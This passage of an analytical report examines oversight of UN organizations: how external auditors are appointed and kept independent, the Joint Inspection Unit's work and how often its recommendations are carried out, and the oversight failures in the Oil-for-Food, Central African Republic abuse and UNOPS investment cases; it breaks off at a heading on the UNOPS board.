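The International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), the world body of national audit offices, has two guidance documents on auditing international institutions, GUID 5090 and GUID 5091. Under this guidance, national audit offices should preferably audit international bodies that run on public money. The auditor should be fully independent, have enough authority and resources to do the work, and have both the right and the duty to report to member states. The auditor should also meet professional and ethical standards and be appointed through an open, fair and transparent process.

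The UN system does well on most of this. Its external auditors come from national audit offices, follow international standards and report to governing bodies. It is weakest on how it appoints them, which varies by agency.

UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, invited competing bids to be its external auditor for the 2024–29 term. South Africa's audit office, AGSA, won after what it called a rigorous process (AGSA, 2023). Bids let member states compare staffing plans, experience and price, but they may choose the cheapest bid, which may come with fewer auditor-weeks.

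Elections to the UN Board of Auditors are more like elections to other UN committees. Indonesia announced its candidacy in 2021, according to the national news agency ANTARA (2025). The country's audit office and foreign ministry then gathered support through what ANTARA called intensive diplomacy. The Assembly made the appointment on 17 November 2025 without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)*.

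ANTARA also said China had represented the Asia-Pacific region on the Board, and the recent membership suggests that regions take turns. The United Kingdom's seat passed to Germany and then France, and Tanzania's went to Chile and then Brazil. If a region settles on one candidate in advance, the Assembly has nobody to compare that candidate with.

Indonesia's audit office may be an excellent choice, and it already had experience at two agencies. But this kind of election depends more on a foreign ministry's skill at collecting promises of votes than on the audit office's skill at auditing. A published assessment of each candidate's staff, past audits and proposed costs would help, but it could also embarrass governments, which is a likely reason they avoid one.

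### Independence from the executive head

External auditors are much better protected from the executive head than internal oversight offices, because their careers and salaries are in their home countries. The Board's rules bar its members and auditors from holding any UN office, and UN employees do not help decide what goes into the reports. Auditors must disclose close relationships with the organizations they examine or with those organizations' staff. They cannot sell those organizations other services, which removes a conflict of interest that has long troubled private audit firms.

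The organizations pay for their own audits, but this is a smaller problem for the auditors' independence than it looks, because the Board decides how much work each audit needs. The Board charges for the expected number of auditor-weeks at the national office's rates, plus airfares, living allowances and a percentage for overheads. Companies pay their auditors too, and the main worry there is that managers can replace an auditor they dislike, which UN managers cannot do.

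The Board's own secretariat, which the UN provides, is a more awkward case. According to a vacancy notice on the job site Impactpool, the executive secretary who runs it works under the Controller, an Assistant Secretary-General who is the UN's senior finance official. The Controller's office is responsible for the accounts that the Board audits.

The Board's rules of procedure do not specify this reporting line, but they leave the hiring to the administration. The Board's chair gives views on the job description and asks to comment on the shortlisted candidates, but does not choose among them.

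Under the rules, the executive secretary cannot change an audit finding, vote in the directors' committee or help decide what reports say. But the job includes organizing the Board's meetings, keeping its records, preparing its budget and advising new members on how the UN works, so the executive secretary learns early what the auditors are worried about. The rules require confidentiality, and a conscientious person can answer to two bosses, but the Board could avoid the problem by hiring and appraising its own executive secretary.

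Executive heads also benefit from the management letters, which are addressed to them, while the governing body receives a separate report. The Board decides which findings are important enough to report to member states, so they may not learn of a problem that it mentions only in a letter.

### Independence from states

The Board's rules forbid its auditors to seek or accept instructions from any individual member state. Its directors and auditors must tell the directors' committee about any official meeting with a government's representatives on the Board's work, and the committee must agree to any substantive position they take. These rules are sensible but hard to enforce against people whose next promotion depends on an office in their own capital.

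The auditor-general's independence at home therefore matters, and it varies widely between countries. China's National Audit Office is part of the State Council, the country's cabinet, and works under the premier. It led the audit of UN headquarters until June 2026, when China was the second-largest contributor to the UN's budget. In Indonesia, parliament chooses the members of the audit board. South Africa's president appointed the current auditor-general, Tsakani Maluleke, on the recommendation of the National Assembly, according to Politicsweb's *President congratulates Auditor-General on UNESCO appointment* (2023).

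An audit office that its government tightly controls at home may still do unbiased work for the UN, because the government may have little interest in how UN-Habitat buys computers and may want a reputation for rigour abroad. Bias is a greater concern where the country has a stake, such as in a peacekeeping mission next door or the hiring of its citizens for senior UN posts. On the UN Board, the other two members can challenge the lead auditor in such a case, but an agency with a single auditor depends on that office's integrity.

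The profession has recently given more weight to the independence of national audit offices in their own countries. At a meeting in Vienna on 16 and 17 November 2026, INTOSAI's governing board raised the Mexico Declaration, which sets out what makes an audit office independent, to the highest rank of INTOSAI's principles. It now ranks equally with the founding Lima Declaration, according to INTOSAI Journal's *INTOSAI Holds its 80th Governing Board Meeting at the Vienna Hofburg* (2026).

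The UN has no matching requirement. Its notice for the 2022 vacancy asked only that candidates be the auditor-general of a member state or hold an equivalent office. A strict test of independence would exclude many countries, and their governments would probably block it. As a smaller step, the Assembly could ask candidates to publish an outside review of their office's independence.

### South Africa's audit of UNESCO

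In mid-September 2026, Maluleke's office sent UNESCO's Executive Board a critical report on the organization's management in 2024 and 2025, especially its recruitment, according to Africa Intelligence's *Auditor general's report criticises former UNESCO leadership and HR practices* (2026). Audrey Azoulay of France was director-general for almost all of that period. Khaled El-Enany of Egypt succeeded her in November 2025.

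Irregular hiring does not necessarily affect an organization's accounts. If UNESCO hires someone without documenting the selection, it can still pay the correct salary and record it correctly. A report on management is therefore the only part of an external audit likely to reveal the problem.

Also in September 2026, the South African office found that the appointment of board members at 15 public training authorities had been irregular, according to the Sunday Times' *AG delivers scathing report on Seta board appointments* (2026). Some members had not gone through mandatory vetting, and officials had not checked the qualifications of others. Ten of the authorities had no documented process for eliminating surplus candidates. The higher education minister, Buti Manamela, had announced the new boards the year before, saying they would bring stability. The audit is good evidence that Maluleke's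 office is willing to criticize a serving minister's department.

In August 2026, the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees South Africa's Auditor-General warned that media reports about the firm that audits the office's own accounts had created a reputational risk, according to the Parliament of South Africa's *Committee on Auditor-General Raises Reputational Risk Concerns*.

The UNESCO report caused unease in Paris, according to Africa Intelligence's *Audit of French national Azoulay’s tenure at UNESCO causes unease in Paris* (2026). The Executive Board's chair, Nasser bin Hamad Al Hinzab, is from Qatar, whose candidate for director-general narrowly lost to Azoulay, who is French, in the final round of voting in 2017.

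That Qatar may have welcomed the audit's findings is a poor reason to doubt them. UNESCO's member states chose the auditors in 2023, when Azoulay was still in office. About six months before the audit, the Joint Inspection Unit (2026) completed a review of UNESCO that also found weak recruitment safeguards. It reported that UNESCO applied procedures inconsistently, documented selection decisions poorly, and relied on improvised workarounds. Vacancy rates were high, especially in the field. The two reviews were not fully independent, since the auditors could read the inspectors' report before finishing their own, but it is unlikely that both invented the same problem.

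The timing raises more reasonable doubts, because the auditors' criticism fell mainly on Azoulay, who no longer ran the organization. The delay does not suggest that they were waiting for her to leave, since a report on 2024 and 2025 could hardly have appeared before 2026. But El-Enany had little reason to resist the findings, because a new director-general can blame a predecessor for bad hiring and use the criticism to justify changes. The auditors will face a harder test when they report on El-Enany's own appointments, which they can do until their term expires at the end of 2029.

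According to the Joint Inspection Unit, UNESCO's Executive Board had acknowledged the inspectors' findings on recruitment, staff confidence and oversight at an earlier session. The Board met again from 8 to 20 October 2026, about three weeks after receiving the audit. The auditors can recommend better hiring rules and check in later years whether UNESCO follows them, but only the director-general and the member states can put them into effect.

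## What does the Joint Inspection Unit add?

OIOS and most external auditors examine one organization at a time. An auditor who finds poorly documented hiring at UNESCO can't easily tell whether other agencies do better, or whether one has already solved the problem. The Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) exists to make that comparison. Its inspectors can examine any of the 28 organizations that have accepted its statute, and they write for those organizations' governing bodies.

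In 2025 the inspectors completed a review of sexual exploitation and abuse that covered all 28 participating organizations. The Joint Inspection Unit's annual report (2026) lists inconsistent definitions, weak screening of personnel and slow accountability among the problems. No agency can fix weak screening alone, because a worker dismissed by one agency can apply to another. Another 2025 review compared the overhead charges that organizations add to donors' projects. The organizations had no common definitions, so a donor who compares two agencies' rates may be comparing different things.

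The Joint Inspection Unit can also spread good practices by comparing organizations. In 2006 the UN system had only two independent audit committees, and the inspectors recommended one for every organization. By 2015, 18 of 22 organizations said they had one, according to the unit's *JIU's contribution to fostering an oversight culture in the United Nations system*. The unit deserves only part of the credit, since the Oil-for-Food scandal was pushing governments in the same direction.

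### Who the inspectors are

The General Assembly created the unit as an experiment in 1966, during a financial crisis, and made it permanent ten years later. Its statute (Joint Inspection Unit, 1976) allows at most 11 inspectors, no two from the same country. They choose their own subjects, can visit any office without notice, and have a right to any document relevant to their work. They can't make decisions for an organization or interfere in its operations.

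Inspectors have better job protection than most heads of oversight. An inspector can be removed early only if all the other inspectors agree that he or she has stopped doing the job properly and the Assembly confirms it. Inspectors may not work for a participating organization, even as consultants, for three years after leaving. Most heads of oversight had no such restriction in 2016.

The selection process is the weaker part. The Assembly's president consults member states and draws up a list of countries to propose candidates, considering geographical balance and rotation. The president then reviews the candidates' qualifications, and the Assembly appoints the inspectors. Under the original procedure, countries were chosen before they proposed candidates. Since 2008, governments have submitted the country and the candidate together, according to the United Nations' *Organizational, administrative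 and other matters*. The president can now compare candidates, but a strong candidate from a country whose turn has not come still has little chance.

Terms last five years and are renewable once. Four terms expired at the end of 2025. The inspectors from Spain and Moldova stayed for second terms, and inspectors from Angola and Switzerland replaced those from Eritrea and Germany. An inspector who wants a second term presumably needs his or her own government's support again, which is a reason not to embarrass it. The unit responds that inspectors serve in a personal capacity. They must also consult one another before finalizing a report, so ten colleagues of other nationalities could object to a slanted one. Consultation is a better safeguard against slant than against a lack of ability.

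Twenty-one staff support the inspectors, along with two junior officers funded by individual governments. OIOS, by comparison, has almost 300 posts. The participating organizations share the Unit's cost, and in 2025 five of them paid 73% of it.

| Contributor | Share of the JIU's costs, 2025 |
|---|---|
| World Food Programme | 22.0% |
| UNICEF | 16.4% |
| United Nations, including UNEP and four other bodies | 14.0% |
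| UNHCR | 10.3% |
| UNDP | 10.2% |
| All others | 27.1% |

No single organization can therefore cut off the unit's funding. But the Secretary-General prepares the unit's budget request after consulting the other executive heads, and appoints its staff after consulting the unit. The Assembly makes the final decision on the budget.

### One review from start to finish

In January 2022 the unit announced its programme of work for the year, which included a study of what organizations do with its reports. Gönke Roscher, who had also written the 2020 review of investigations, was the inspector in charge. Her team had an evaluation officer, a research assistant and five interns. In September 2023 she discussed her first findings with the officials who handle the unit's business in each organization, and the report came out in 2024.

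*Review of consideration of and action taken on the reports and recommendations* (Roscher, 2024) found that only the World Food Programme and UNIDO sent the unit's reports to member states immediately, as the statute requires. Most organizations waited until they submitted the reports to their governing bodies. Fourteen organizations said they had carried out a 2017 recommendation to propose to their governing bodies a concrete course of action on each report, but only four had fully done so.

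Roscher made six formal recommendations and 21 informal ones. One of the formal ones concerned the joint replies that organizations send through the Chief Executives Board, the forum of UN executive heads. These replies often said that organizations "partially support" a recommendation. Roscher thought the phrase misleading because the unit's tracking system has no such answer. An organization must accept a recommendation, reject it, call it irrelevant or say that it is still considering it.

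In February 2025, the organizations partially supported this recommendation too. They explained in the United Nations' *Review of consideration of and action taken on the reports and recommendations* (2025) that an observation can be correct even though the proposed remedy costs too much or falls outside an organization's remit. That is a fair point, but the Board's staff merge the replies without saying which organization gave which answer, so member states cannot tell from the joint reply who intends to act.

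The Assembly's budget committee took up the report in February and March 2025, and the Assembly adopted resolution 79/281 without a vote on 11 April, more than three years after the study began. The Assembly only took note of Roscher's review and the organizations' comments.

The rest of the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Joint Inspection Unit* (2025), offers the unit more support than practical help. The Assembly reaffirmed the unit's independence, asked executive heads again to distribute reports on time, and invited governing bodies to give the recommendations "unselective and due consideration". It also noted with concern that some organizations follow the unit's advice much less than others, and asked the unit to improve this "without damaging the strength of recommendations", as it had in 2024. The unit can write clearer recommendations, but it can't vote for them in the governing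 bodies, where the states that adopted the resolution also sit.

The most concrete result was a new tracking system. The old one dated from 2012 and could no longer be upgraded. Roscher recommended that the Assembly pay for a replacement, and it included $140,400 for one in the 2025 budget. The organizations complained that the unit should have used the normal budget procedure instead of a recommendation. The unit introduced the new system in December 2025 and planned a formal launch by the end of March 2026. In mid-April the Assembly was still looking forward to the launch, and it told the Secretary-General to support the work "within existing resources", according to the UN General Assembly's *Joint Inspection Unit* (2026).

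### How often organizations follow the advice

Between 2017 and 2024, organizations accepted 78.8% of the unit's recommendations and said they had carried out 81.2% of those, or 64% of everything the unit recommended.

| Year of recommendation | Accepted | Implemented, share of accepted | Implemented, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 78.9% | 92.7% | 73.2% |
| 2019 | 83.6% | 90.9% | 75.9% |
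| 2021 | 78.9% | 80.2% | 63.3% |
| 2023 | 69.3% | 54.4% | 37.7% |
| 2024 | 58.9% | 51.2% | 30.1% |
| 2017–2024 | 78.8% | 81.2% | 64.0% |

The figures for recent years are low mostly because organizations need time to act on recommendations. The older rows suggest that about a quarter of recommendations never take effect.

According to the annual report, organizations rejected 9.3% of recommendations and called 3.7% irrelevant. These two figures are probably swapped, since the rejection rate was no higher than 6.5% in any single year and "not relevant" was the more common answer in seven of the eight years. If so, organizations rarely reject a recommendation outright and more often say that it does not apply to them. Many have given no clear reason, which the new tracking system requires.

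Acceptance depends heavily on the subject. Organizations accepted 87.7% of the recommendations meant to improve efficiency but only 38.9% of those that the unit classed as bringing significant financial savings. Another 44.4% of the savings recommendations were still under consideration. Savings recommendations usually mean closing or merging something that people in the organization will defend.

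Organizations also differ in how they respond to the unit's reports. UNDP accepted only 64% of recommendations but reported carrying out nearly all of those. The telecommunications agency, ITU, accepted 87% but had carried out only 40% of those. UNDP's approach is more useful to member states, who can at least see which recommendations it has refused. The nuclear agency, the IAEA, had the lowest acceptance rate, 44%. It called 38% of recommendations irrelevant, and its governing body does not consider the unit's reports at all.

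All of these rates are self-reported by the organizations, and Roscher's finding about the 14 organizations shows how inaccurate self-reports can be. The unit's 2026 programme includes a review meant to test their accuracy. Inspectors will sample recommendations at least five years old that organizations have marked as closed, and check what actually happened.

### No power to compel

The Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) accepts that it cannot enforce anything. It wrote in *Responding to Audience Questions*, after the June 2026 panel on oversight, that nobody created it to be a "policeman". Its recommendations take effect when governing bodies act on them, as some have. In 2021 the weather agency's Executive Council ordered its secretary-general to carry out all four formal recommendations from a JIU review and to address 27 informal ones. A 2019 JIU review of UNAIDS led its board to set up an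 independent oversight committee, which began work in 2022, according to UN Today, a magazine for UN staff. After the crisis at UNOPS, the boards of several agencies asked the unit to examine their own supervision.

An executive head can delay an inspection if the governing body does not support the inspectors. In 2021 the unit began a review of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and the director-general asked it to wait until spring 2024. The statute lets inspectors make inquiries whenever they decide, but the Joint Inspection Unit (2022) suspended the review, reported the matter to the Assembly and refused to commit to the proposed date. That date fell after FAO's 2023 election, in which the director-general won a second term. The timing may be a coincidence, since the pandemic was disrupting inspections everywhere in 2021. The unit later resumed the work and issued the report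 in its 2023 series.

The unit also makes little use of its power to investigate. The statute gives inspectors "the broadest powers of investigation" into efficiency and the proper use of funds, and the Assembly still calls the unit an investigation body. But the unit now says its reviews do not establish whether an individual did wrong. It has received 18 allegations of misconduct since 2015, and it passes such cases on or tells complainants where to take them. The shipping agency's rules still name the JIU as a possible investigator of its own head, so the agency should find out whether the unit would take such a case.

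### Delay and overlap

The unit's reports are slow partly because of staffing problems. Of the 14 reviews on its list in 2025, it finished six, postponed one and carried seven into 2026. Research assistants typically work on two or three reviews at once.

The organizations add to the delay. The statute gives them six months to comment on a report that concerns several of them. They used to take 10.5 months on average but had cut this to 5.5 by 2020–21. A governing body that meets once a year may then need several more months to consider the report. The delay hardly matters for a study of overhead rates, but it makes the procedure useless against a fraud in progress.

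The unit also adds to the oversight fatigue that the June 2026 panel discussed. To limit this, it meets OIOS and the Board of Auditors twice a year to compare plans, and asks about recent audits before it starts a review. It argues that full coordination is impossible because oversight bodies carry out hundreds of audits and evaluations across the system each year, and that attempting it could weaken independence. Some overlap is useful. When South Africa's auditors criticized hiring at UNESCO in 2026, the inspectors' earlier findings made the criticism harder to dismiss.

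### The unit under UN80

UN80, the Secretary-General's cost-cutting reform, has not changed the unit's mandate. The United Nations' *Shifting Paradigms* (2025) lists restructuring ideas in areas such as peace and security, shared services and data, but not oversight. The United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) proposed cutting funding by 15.1% and posts by 18.8% from 2025 levels. That revision has an entry for OIOS but none for the part of the budget that includes the JIU. The Assembly largely approved the cuts, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

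Abolishing the unit would save the UN's own budget little, since the UN pays only a seventh of the cost. A merger with another oversight body is a more plausible threat, and was raised at the June 2026 panel. The unit replied that internal oversight, external audit and system-wide reviews serve different purposes. It would rather share training, data tools and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity. The unit is defending its own existence, but merging it with OIOS would put inspectors who now answer only to governing bodies under the Secretary-General's authority. Its inspectors have long recommended combining audit, investigation, inspection and evaluation inside each organization, where those functions already work under the same executive head.

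The unit's workload is growing. The International Organization for Migration will become its 29th participating organization on 1 January 2027, but the limit of 11 inspectors has not changed since 1976.

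## Why did oversight fail in the Oil-for-Food, Central African Republic and UNOPS cases?

OIOS audited the Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq for years without examining the contracts that Iraq used to collect kickbacks. In 2015 the head of OIOS opened an investigation of a human rights official who had passed on reports of child abuse by peacekeepers in the Central African Republic. At UNOPS, the UN's project-services office, auditors questioned an investment scheme, but it still lost millions of dollars. After each scandal, outsiders examined the overseers as well as the people accused of wrongdoing, which seldom happens.

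### Oil-for-Food: six auditors for billions of dollars

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council banned most trade with Iraq. The Oil-for-Food programme was an exception meant to relieve shortages of food and medicine. From December 1996, Iraq could sell oil if the buyers paid into a UN-controlled bank account. The money paid for these goods and, later, spare parts for the oil industry. But the agreement let the Iraqi government choose the oil buyers and most of the suppliers, and it used that power to collect secret surcharges and kickbacks.

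Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed an outside committee to investigate in April 2004, and the Security Council endorsed the decision, according to Human Rights Voices' *Volcker Briefing Paper (Internal Audit Reports)* (2005). Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, chaired it. The other members were Richard Goldstone, a South African judge, and Mark Pieth, a Swiss law professor. They had full access to the UN's audit records, including the auditors' working papers. The committee also investigated a matter that made Annan's own position awkward, which was that his son had been affiliated with a company that the UN hired to inspect imports.

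Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth (2005), in the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Interim Report*, counted only two audit posts for the programme in 1996–97 and six in 2002–03. The table shows those numbers alongside the audits listed in the committee's *Internal Audit Reports on the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), published a month earlier. The auditors also covered the UN Compensation Commission, which used part of Iraq's oil revenue to pay victims of the invasion of Kuwait.

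| Years | Audit posts | Audits of the programme | Audits of the Compensation Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–97 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1998–99 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2000–01 | 5 | 13 | 3 |
| 2002–03 | 6 | 20 | 7 |

Another four audits in 2004 brought the total to 55. OIOS had an auditor in Baghdad from 1997 who sent observations to local managers, but it issued no full audit report on the programme until April 1999.

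UN peacekeeping missions had an agreed level of one auditor for every $100 million of yearly spending. The programme's spending peaked at almost $16 billion in 2000, so by that measure it needed about 160 auditors. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since large purchases of wheat take fewer auditors per dollar to check than a mission with its own vehicles, fuel and payroll. But even 16 auditors would have been nearly three times the number it had.

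The administrative accounts of the programme and the Compensation Commission paid for the auditors' posts, so OIOS had to negotiate with the managers it audited. In August 2000 the head of OIOS, Dileep Nair, proposed assessing the programme's risks, and OIOS arranged for the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to help for about $70,000. Benon Sevan, who ran the programme, refused to pay in May 2001, saying the programme's future was uncertain. Around the same time, Sevan's office moved into new premises in New York, which added more than $3 million to its costs that year.

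Sevan also had a private reason to avoid scrutiny. Volcker and colleagues concluded that between 1998 and 2001 he had asked Iraq to allocate oil to a trading company, which made about $1.5 million from it. Sevan denied asking. He did support some audits, though. In 1999 he pressed for audits of the agencies working in northern Iraq, and in 2001 he scolded subordinates for failing to track auditors' recommendations.

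OIOS hardly asked for more auditors, so Sevan's control of the money does not fully explain the shortage. Volcker and colleagues knew of no occasion when OIOS had told the Secretary-General or the General Assembly that it was badly understaffed. They found only one refused request for a post, at the Compensation Commission.

### What the auditors left out

Only four of the 55 audits touched on the programme's headquarters in New York. None checked whether Iraq was paying fair prices for goods of decent quality or selling its oil at a fair price, although the contracts were in New York and OIOS had the right to read them. The US Government Accountability Office (2005) noted that OIOS had not examined how headquarters oversaw almost $40 billion in contracts for central and southern Iraq.

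OIOS staff explained to the committee that they were short of people, that they thought the greatest risks were in Iraq, and that the programme's managers had advised them to concentrate there. They also said they had believed the contracts were outside their remit because a committee of Security Council members approved them. Volcker and colleagues called this belief wrong, since approval by diplomats did not stop auditors from checking prices.

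The auditors' choices are harder to defend given what they did examine. In March 2001 *The New York Times* reported that Iraq was demanding kickbacks. In May OIOS issued a report on petty cash at the UN's Baghdad office. OIOS had already covered hazard pay and whether staff answered their radios. Six people could not have checked every contract, but they could have compared the prices in a few dozen with market prices.

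Volcker and colleagues thought a thorough audit could have uncovered or confirmed the kickback schemes. The claim that it could have confirmed them is more convincing, because the UN's negotiators and some Council members had worried about this kind of abuse from the start. Better audits would have given member states evidence that was harder to ignore, though these states might still have ignored it, since Iraq's trading partners sat on the Council.

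The committee called the auditors committed and diligent, and found that they had achieved more than their small numbers would suggest. The problem was often that managers did not act on their recommendations. When auditors returned to a housing programme in northern Iraq, they found that managers had carried out only 11 of 45 recommendations and had wrongly reported another 12 as done.

### Who saw the Oil-for-Food audits

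Audit reports went to the programme's managers, the UN's finance and management officials, and the Board of Auditors. The Security Council, which had created the programme, did not receive them. In August 2000 Nair proposed reporting to the Council directly. Sevan objected that this would blur the line between internal and external audit. Nair told the committee that the Deputy Secretary-General then telephoned to refuse, and Nair dropped the idea.

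OIOS could still report to the General Assembly, but it held back. Its yearly reports gave no overall picture of the programme's risks and did not mention the critical recommendations that managers had failed to carry out. OIOS had negotiated the wording with Sevan, which probably made the reports less candid. Nair said he had not wanted to overwhelm member states with paper, and that they seemed uninterested. He had received only one question about the programme from a member state, Iraq.

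OIOS did insist in a dispute over the Compensation Commission. Its auditors recommended cutting awards by more than $500 million, according to the GAO. The commission asked the UN's lawyers for an opinion, and in November 2002 they concluded that auditors could check the commission's arithmetic but not its legal reasoning. OIOS kept auditing everything and told the Secretary-General and the Assembly about the dispute. Volcker and colleagues found no record that either had acted, and the commission rejected most of the auditors' recommendations.

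Volcker presented the final report to the Security Council in September 2005 and blamed the Secretariat, member states and the Council, according to UN News' *No single nation can match UN; credibility must be restored, says Volcker* (2005). The United Nations reported that Annan accepted responsibility for his own failures and noted that the committee had credited the programme with successes. Fraud Intelligence's *UN oil for food* described the reforms, which included rules to protect whistle-blowers and an Ethics Office to apply them.

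The committee had also wanted an independent board to supervise OIOS and ensure it had enough money, with staffing set by a formula rather than by bargaining with managers. The General Assembly instead created the Independent Audit Advisory Committee, which can only advise. Member states' dues now pay for most of OIOS's work, so a manager in Sevan's position would have less power to refuse an audit.

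### The Central African Republic: investigating the messenger

In May and June 2014 a UN human rights officer and UNICEF staff interviewed six boys at a camp for displaced people in Bangui, the capital. The boys said that peacekeepers, mostly French, had sexually abused them or other children in return for food or small sums of money. The Security Council had authorized the French deployment, but the UN did not command the soldiers.

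The UN did little with this information. The head of the mission's human rights section buried the allegations in long reports about other abuses and encouraged the head of mission to keep the allegations quiet. A local charity spent two hours with the children and did not go back. UNICEF located the children and got them proper care only in May 2015, after the press reported the story.

Ban Ki-moon, Annan's successor, appointed a panel in June 2015 under Marie Deschamps, a former judge of Canada's Supreme Court. Ban ordered UN staff to cooperate and gave the panel access to OIOS's files, except those on unrelated investigations. The panel conducted more than 130 interviews. It did not investigate the abuse itself, partly to spare the children more interviews, and it identified officials by post rather than by name.

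Deschamps, Jallow and Sooka (2015) found in *Taking Action on Sexual Exploitation and Abuse by Peacekeepers* that three officials had abused their authority. One ran the mission, another ran its human rights section, and the third was the head of OIOS, whom the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistle-blowers, later identified as Carman Lapointe-Young.

The case against Lapointe-Young concerned Anders Kompass, a Swedish director in the UN's human rights office in Geneva. In July 2014 Kompass told French diplomats about the allegations and gave them the interview notes, which included the children's names. French investigators were in Bangui within days. Kompass told the deputy head of the human rights office on 7 August that he had shared the notes, and nobody there complained for seven months.

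In March 2015 the High Commissioner for Human Rights, who ran the office, learned that Kompass had been the source. The High Commissioner already suspected Kompass of a separate leak, but OIOS was about to close that case for lack of evidence. After Kompass refused a request to resign, the High Commissioner discussed the matter with Lapointe-Young and the director of the Ethics Office, among others, on 20 March and 8 April. On 9 April the High Commissioner asked OIOS for a formal investigation, and Lapointe-Young opened one within hours.

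At OIOS, staff normally assess a complaint before the director of investigations decides whether to pursue it. Lapointe-Young skipped that process in only a few cases, two of which concerned Kompass. The panel thought she had failed to ask obvious questions, such as why anyone called the disclosure a leak when France had acknowledged the notes in writing, or why the matter had become urgent after so many months.

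Opening the case also allowed management to suspend Kompass, which the UN could do only if he was under investigation. It suspended him on 17 April, and the UN Dispute Tribunal lifted the suspension in May.

The High Commissioner's worry had some basis. The Deschamps panel thought that Kompass should have obtained a written promise to protect the children's identities, and that sharing raw interview notes was unusual. But UN staff who knew about the names in August 2014 had done nothing to protect the children, so the panel doubted that those staff saw much danger at the time.

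Lapointe-Young's job protections, including a single term that was about to end, did not prevent any of this. The High Commissioner held a comparable rank, and the panel cleared him of abusing his authority partly because she was senior enough to refuse. The panel described her as eager to move the case forward but did not establish why. She may have been used to helping senior colleagues with their problems, a habit that contract rules would not change.

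OIOS's investigators behaved more independently than their head. The High Commissioner had said that Kompass was suspended because he might destroy evidence, but the investigators saw no such risk. They closed both cases against him without finding misconduct, the second in January 2016, according to Fox News' *Whistleblower cleared in CAfrican Republic sex abuse case*. The second investigation lasted nine months.

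Kompass resigned later that year. In a statement quoted in VOA's *UN Sex Abuse Whistleblower Resigns*, he cited the "complete impunity" of the officials the panel had criticized. Lapointe-Young had left when her term ended in September 2015, three months before the panel reported.

The panel recommended guidelines for the heads of independent offices and for other senior officials who deal with them. Ban promised an urgent review of the recommendations (UN News 2015), and in 2016 he set up an office to coordinate the UN's work against sexual exploitation and abuse (OIOS 2026). But in July 2025 OIOS auditors found that projects for survivors in the Central African Republic had not adequately met their needs (allAfrica, *Audit Delivers Damning Verdict On UN Support*). OIOS published this finding, which was unwelcome to the UN, but did not announce it. The New Humanitarian had exposed the shortcomings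 the year before.

### Protection for people who report wrongdoing

Investigators learn about most misconduct from colleagues of the person responsible, and those colleagues will keep quiet if they expect to lose their jobs for reporting it. Protection against retaliation is meant to reassure them. When a staff member asks the UN's Ethics Office for protection, the office first decides whether the harm they describe is plausibly connected to their report. If OIOS then investigates and confirms the complaint, the Ethics Office recommends a remedy to management.

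Kompass never asked for this protection and maintained that passing on the notes had been part of the job and that the deputy high commissioner had known about it. If Kompass had applied, the Ethics Office would have had to assess the request and OIOS might have had to investigate it. The heads of both offices had already attended meetings with the superior who wanted Kompass disciplined. Deschamps and colleagues criticized the director of the Ethics Office for attending, but found no abuse of authority because the director had made no decision about Kompass.

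The scheme also did nothing for the junior human rights officer who had interviewed the boys and bypassed a superior to send the notes to Geneva. Colleagues who saw what happened to Kompass, an experienced director, had reason to wonder how they would be treated.

Several staff members went public with similar stories, and the Joint Inspection Unit reviewed the whistleblower rules of 28 organizations. *Review of whistle-blower policies and practices in United Nations system organizations* (Cronin and Afifi, 2018) made nine recommendations to the organizations' executive heads. According to Third World Network, a research and campaign group based in Malaysia, the inspectors and their team interviewed more than 400 people and surveyed staff across the system. Only 17 of those interviewed had reported both wrongdoing and retaliation.

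According to Devex's *UN's lack of protection for whistleblowers*, the inspectors found inconsistent policies that worked poorly in practice, and concluded that staff who saw misconduct were unlikely to report it. The 17 interviews are weak evidence of how common retaliation is, since people with bad experiences have more reason to come forward. The survey is better evidence of reluctance to report. Even if retaliation is rare, staff who believe it is common will not report misconduct to oversight offices.

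### UNOPS: doubts that stopped nothing

UNOPS manages building projects and purchases for governments and other UN bodies, and is funded by the fees it charges them. In the 2010s it took in more than it spent. An agency that depends on donors would normally have to put a surplus towards the next year's work, but UNOPS depended on fees. Auditors and member states had suggested uses for the money, but UNOPS followed none of their suggestions, according to Devex's *An inside look at the UNOPS scandal*. It invested in S3i, a scheme that was supposed to attract private money for housing and renewable energy in poorer countries.

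Devex's *Review slams culture of fear, potential fraud, other failings at UNOPS* reported that UNOPS put $63 million into eight projects and hoped to attract between $20 billion and $50 billion. The plans included 1.3 million homes in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. Devex's *What went wrong with UNOPS' ambitious impact investing initiative* reported that tens of millions went to a Singapore company, Sustainable Housing Solutions, that had never handled anything of that size. The deputy executive director, who ran the scheme, went on leave in December 2021 while OIOS was investigating. The executive director, Grete Faremo, resigned in May 2022.

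In August 2022, at its executive board's request, UNOPS hired the accounting firm KPMG for two reviews. One was to find the root causes of the failure, and the other covered governance, risk management and internal controls, according to KPMG's *Third party review of effectiveness of the UNOPS oversight mechanisms*. UNOPS was therefore both the client and the subject of the reviews, but its leaders had changed by then, and the acting head had good reason to want the faults exposed. Devex reported that the reviewers found a culture of fear, with staff worried about dismissal. This fear matters for oversight because frightened staff tend to tell auditors only what they are asked.

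Auditors had been questioning how UNOPS chose the investments for some time before the scandal became public. Their doubts appeared in the Board of Auditors' report on the 2021 accounts, which came out in September 2022, four months after Faremo had resigned. The Board gave a clean opinion but added an "emphasis of matter" about S3i, according to UNOPS's *Report on the implementation of the recommendations* (2022). Auditors use this to direct readers to something important that the accounts already disclose.

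Some warnings may have come much earlier. Kapila (2022), a former UN official and a persistent critic of UNOPS's management, wrote that staff had raised compliance problems with one of the partners in 2017 and objected to a Mexican energy project in 2018. He also wrote that someone had approached OIOS in 2019 without effect, and that the ethics, audit and complaints offices had all answered personally to Faremo. Other accounts do not confirm these claims. If the 2019 claim is true, OIOS missed a chance to intervene more than two years before the deputy executive director went on leave.

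### Why the UNOPS board did not act

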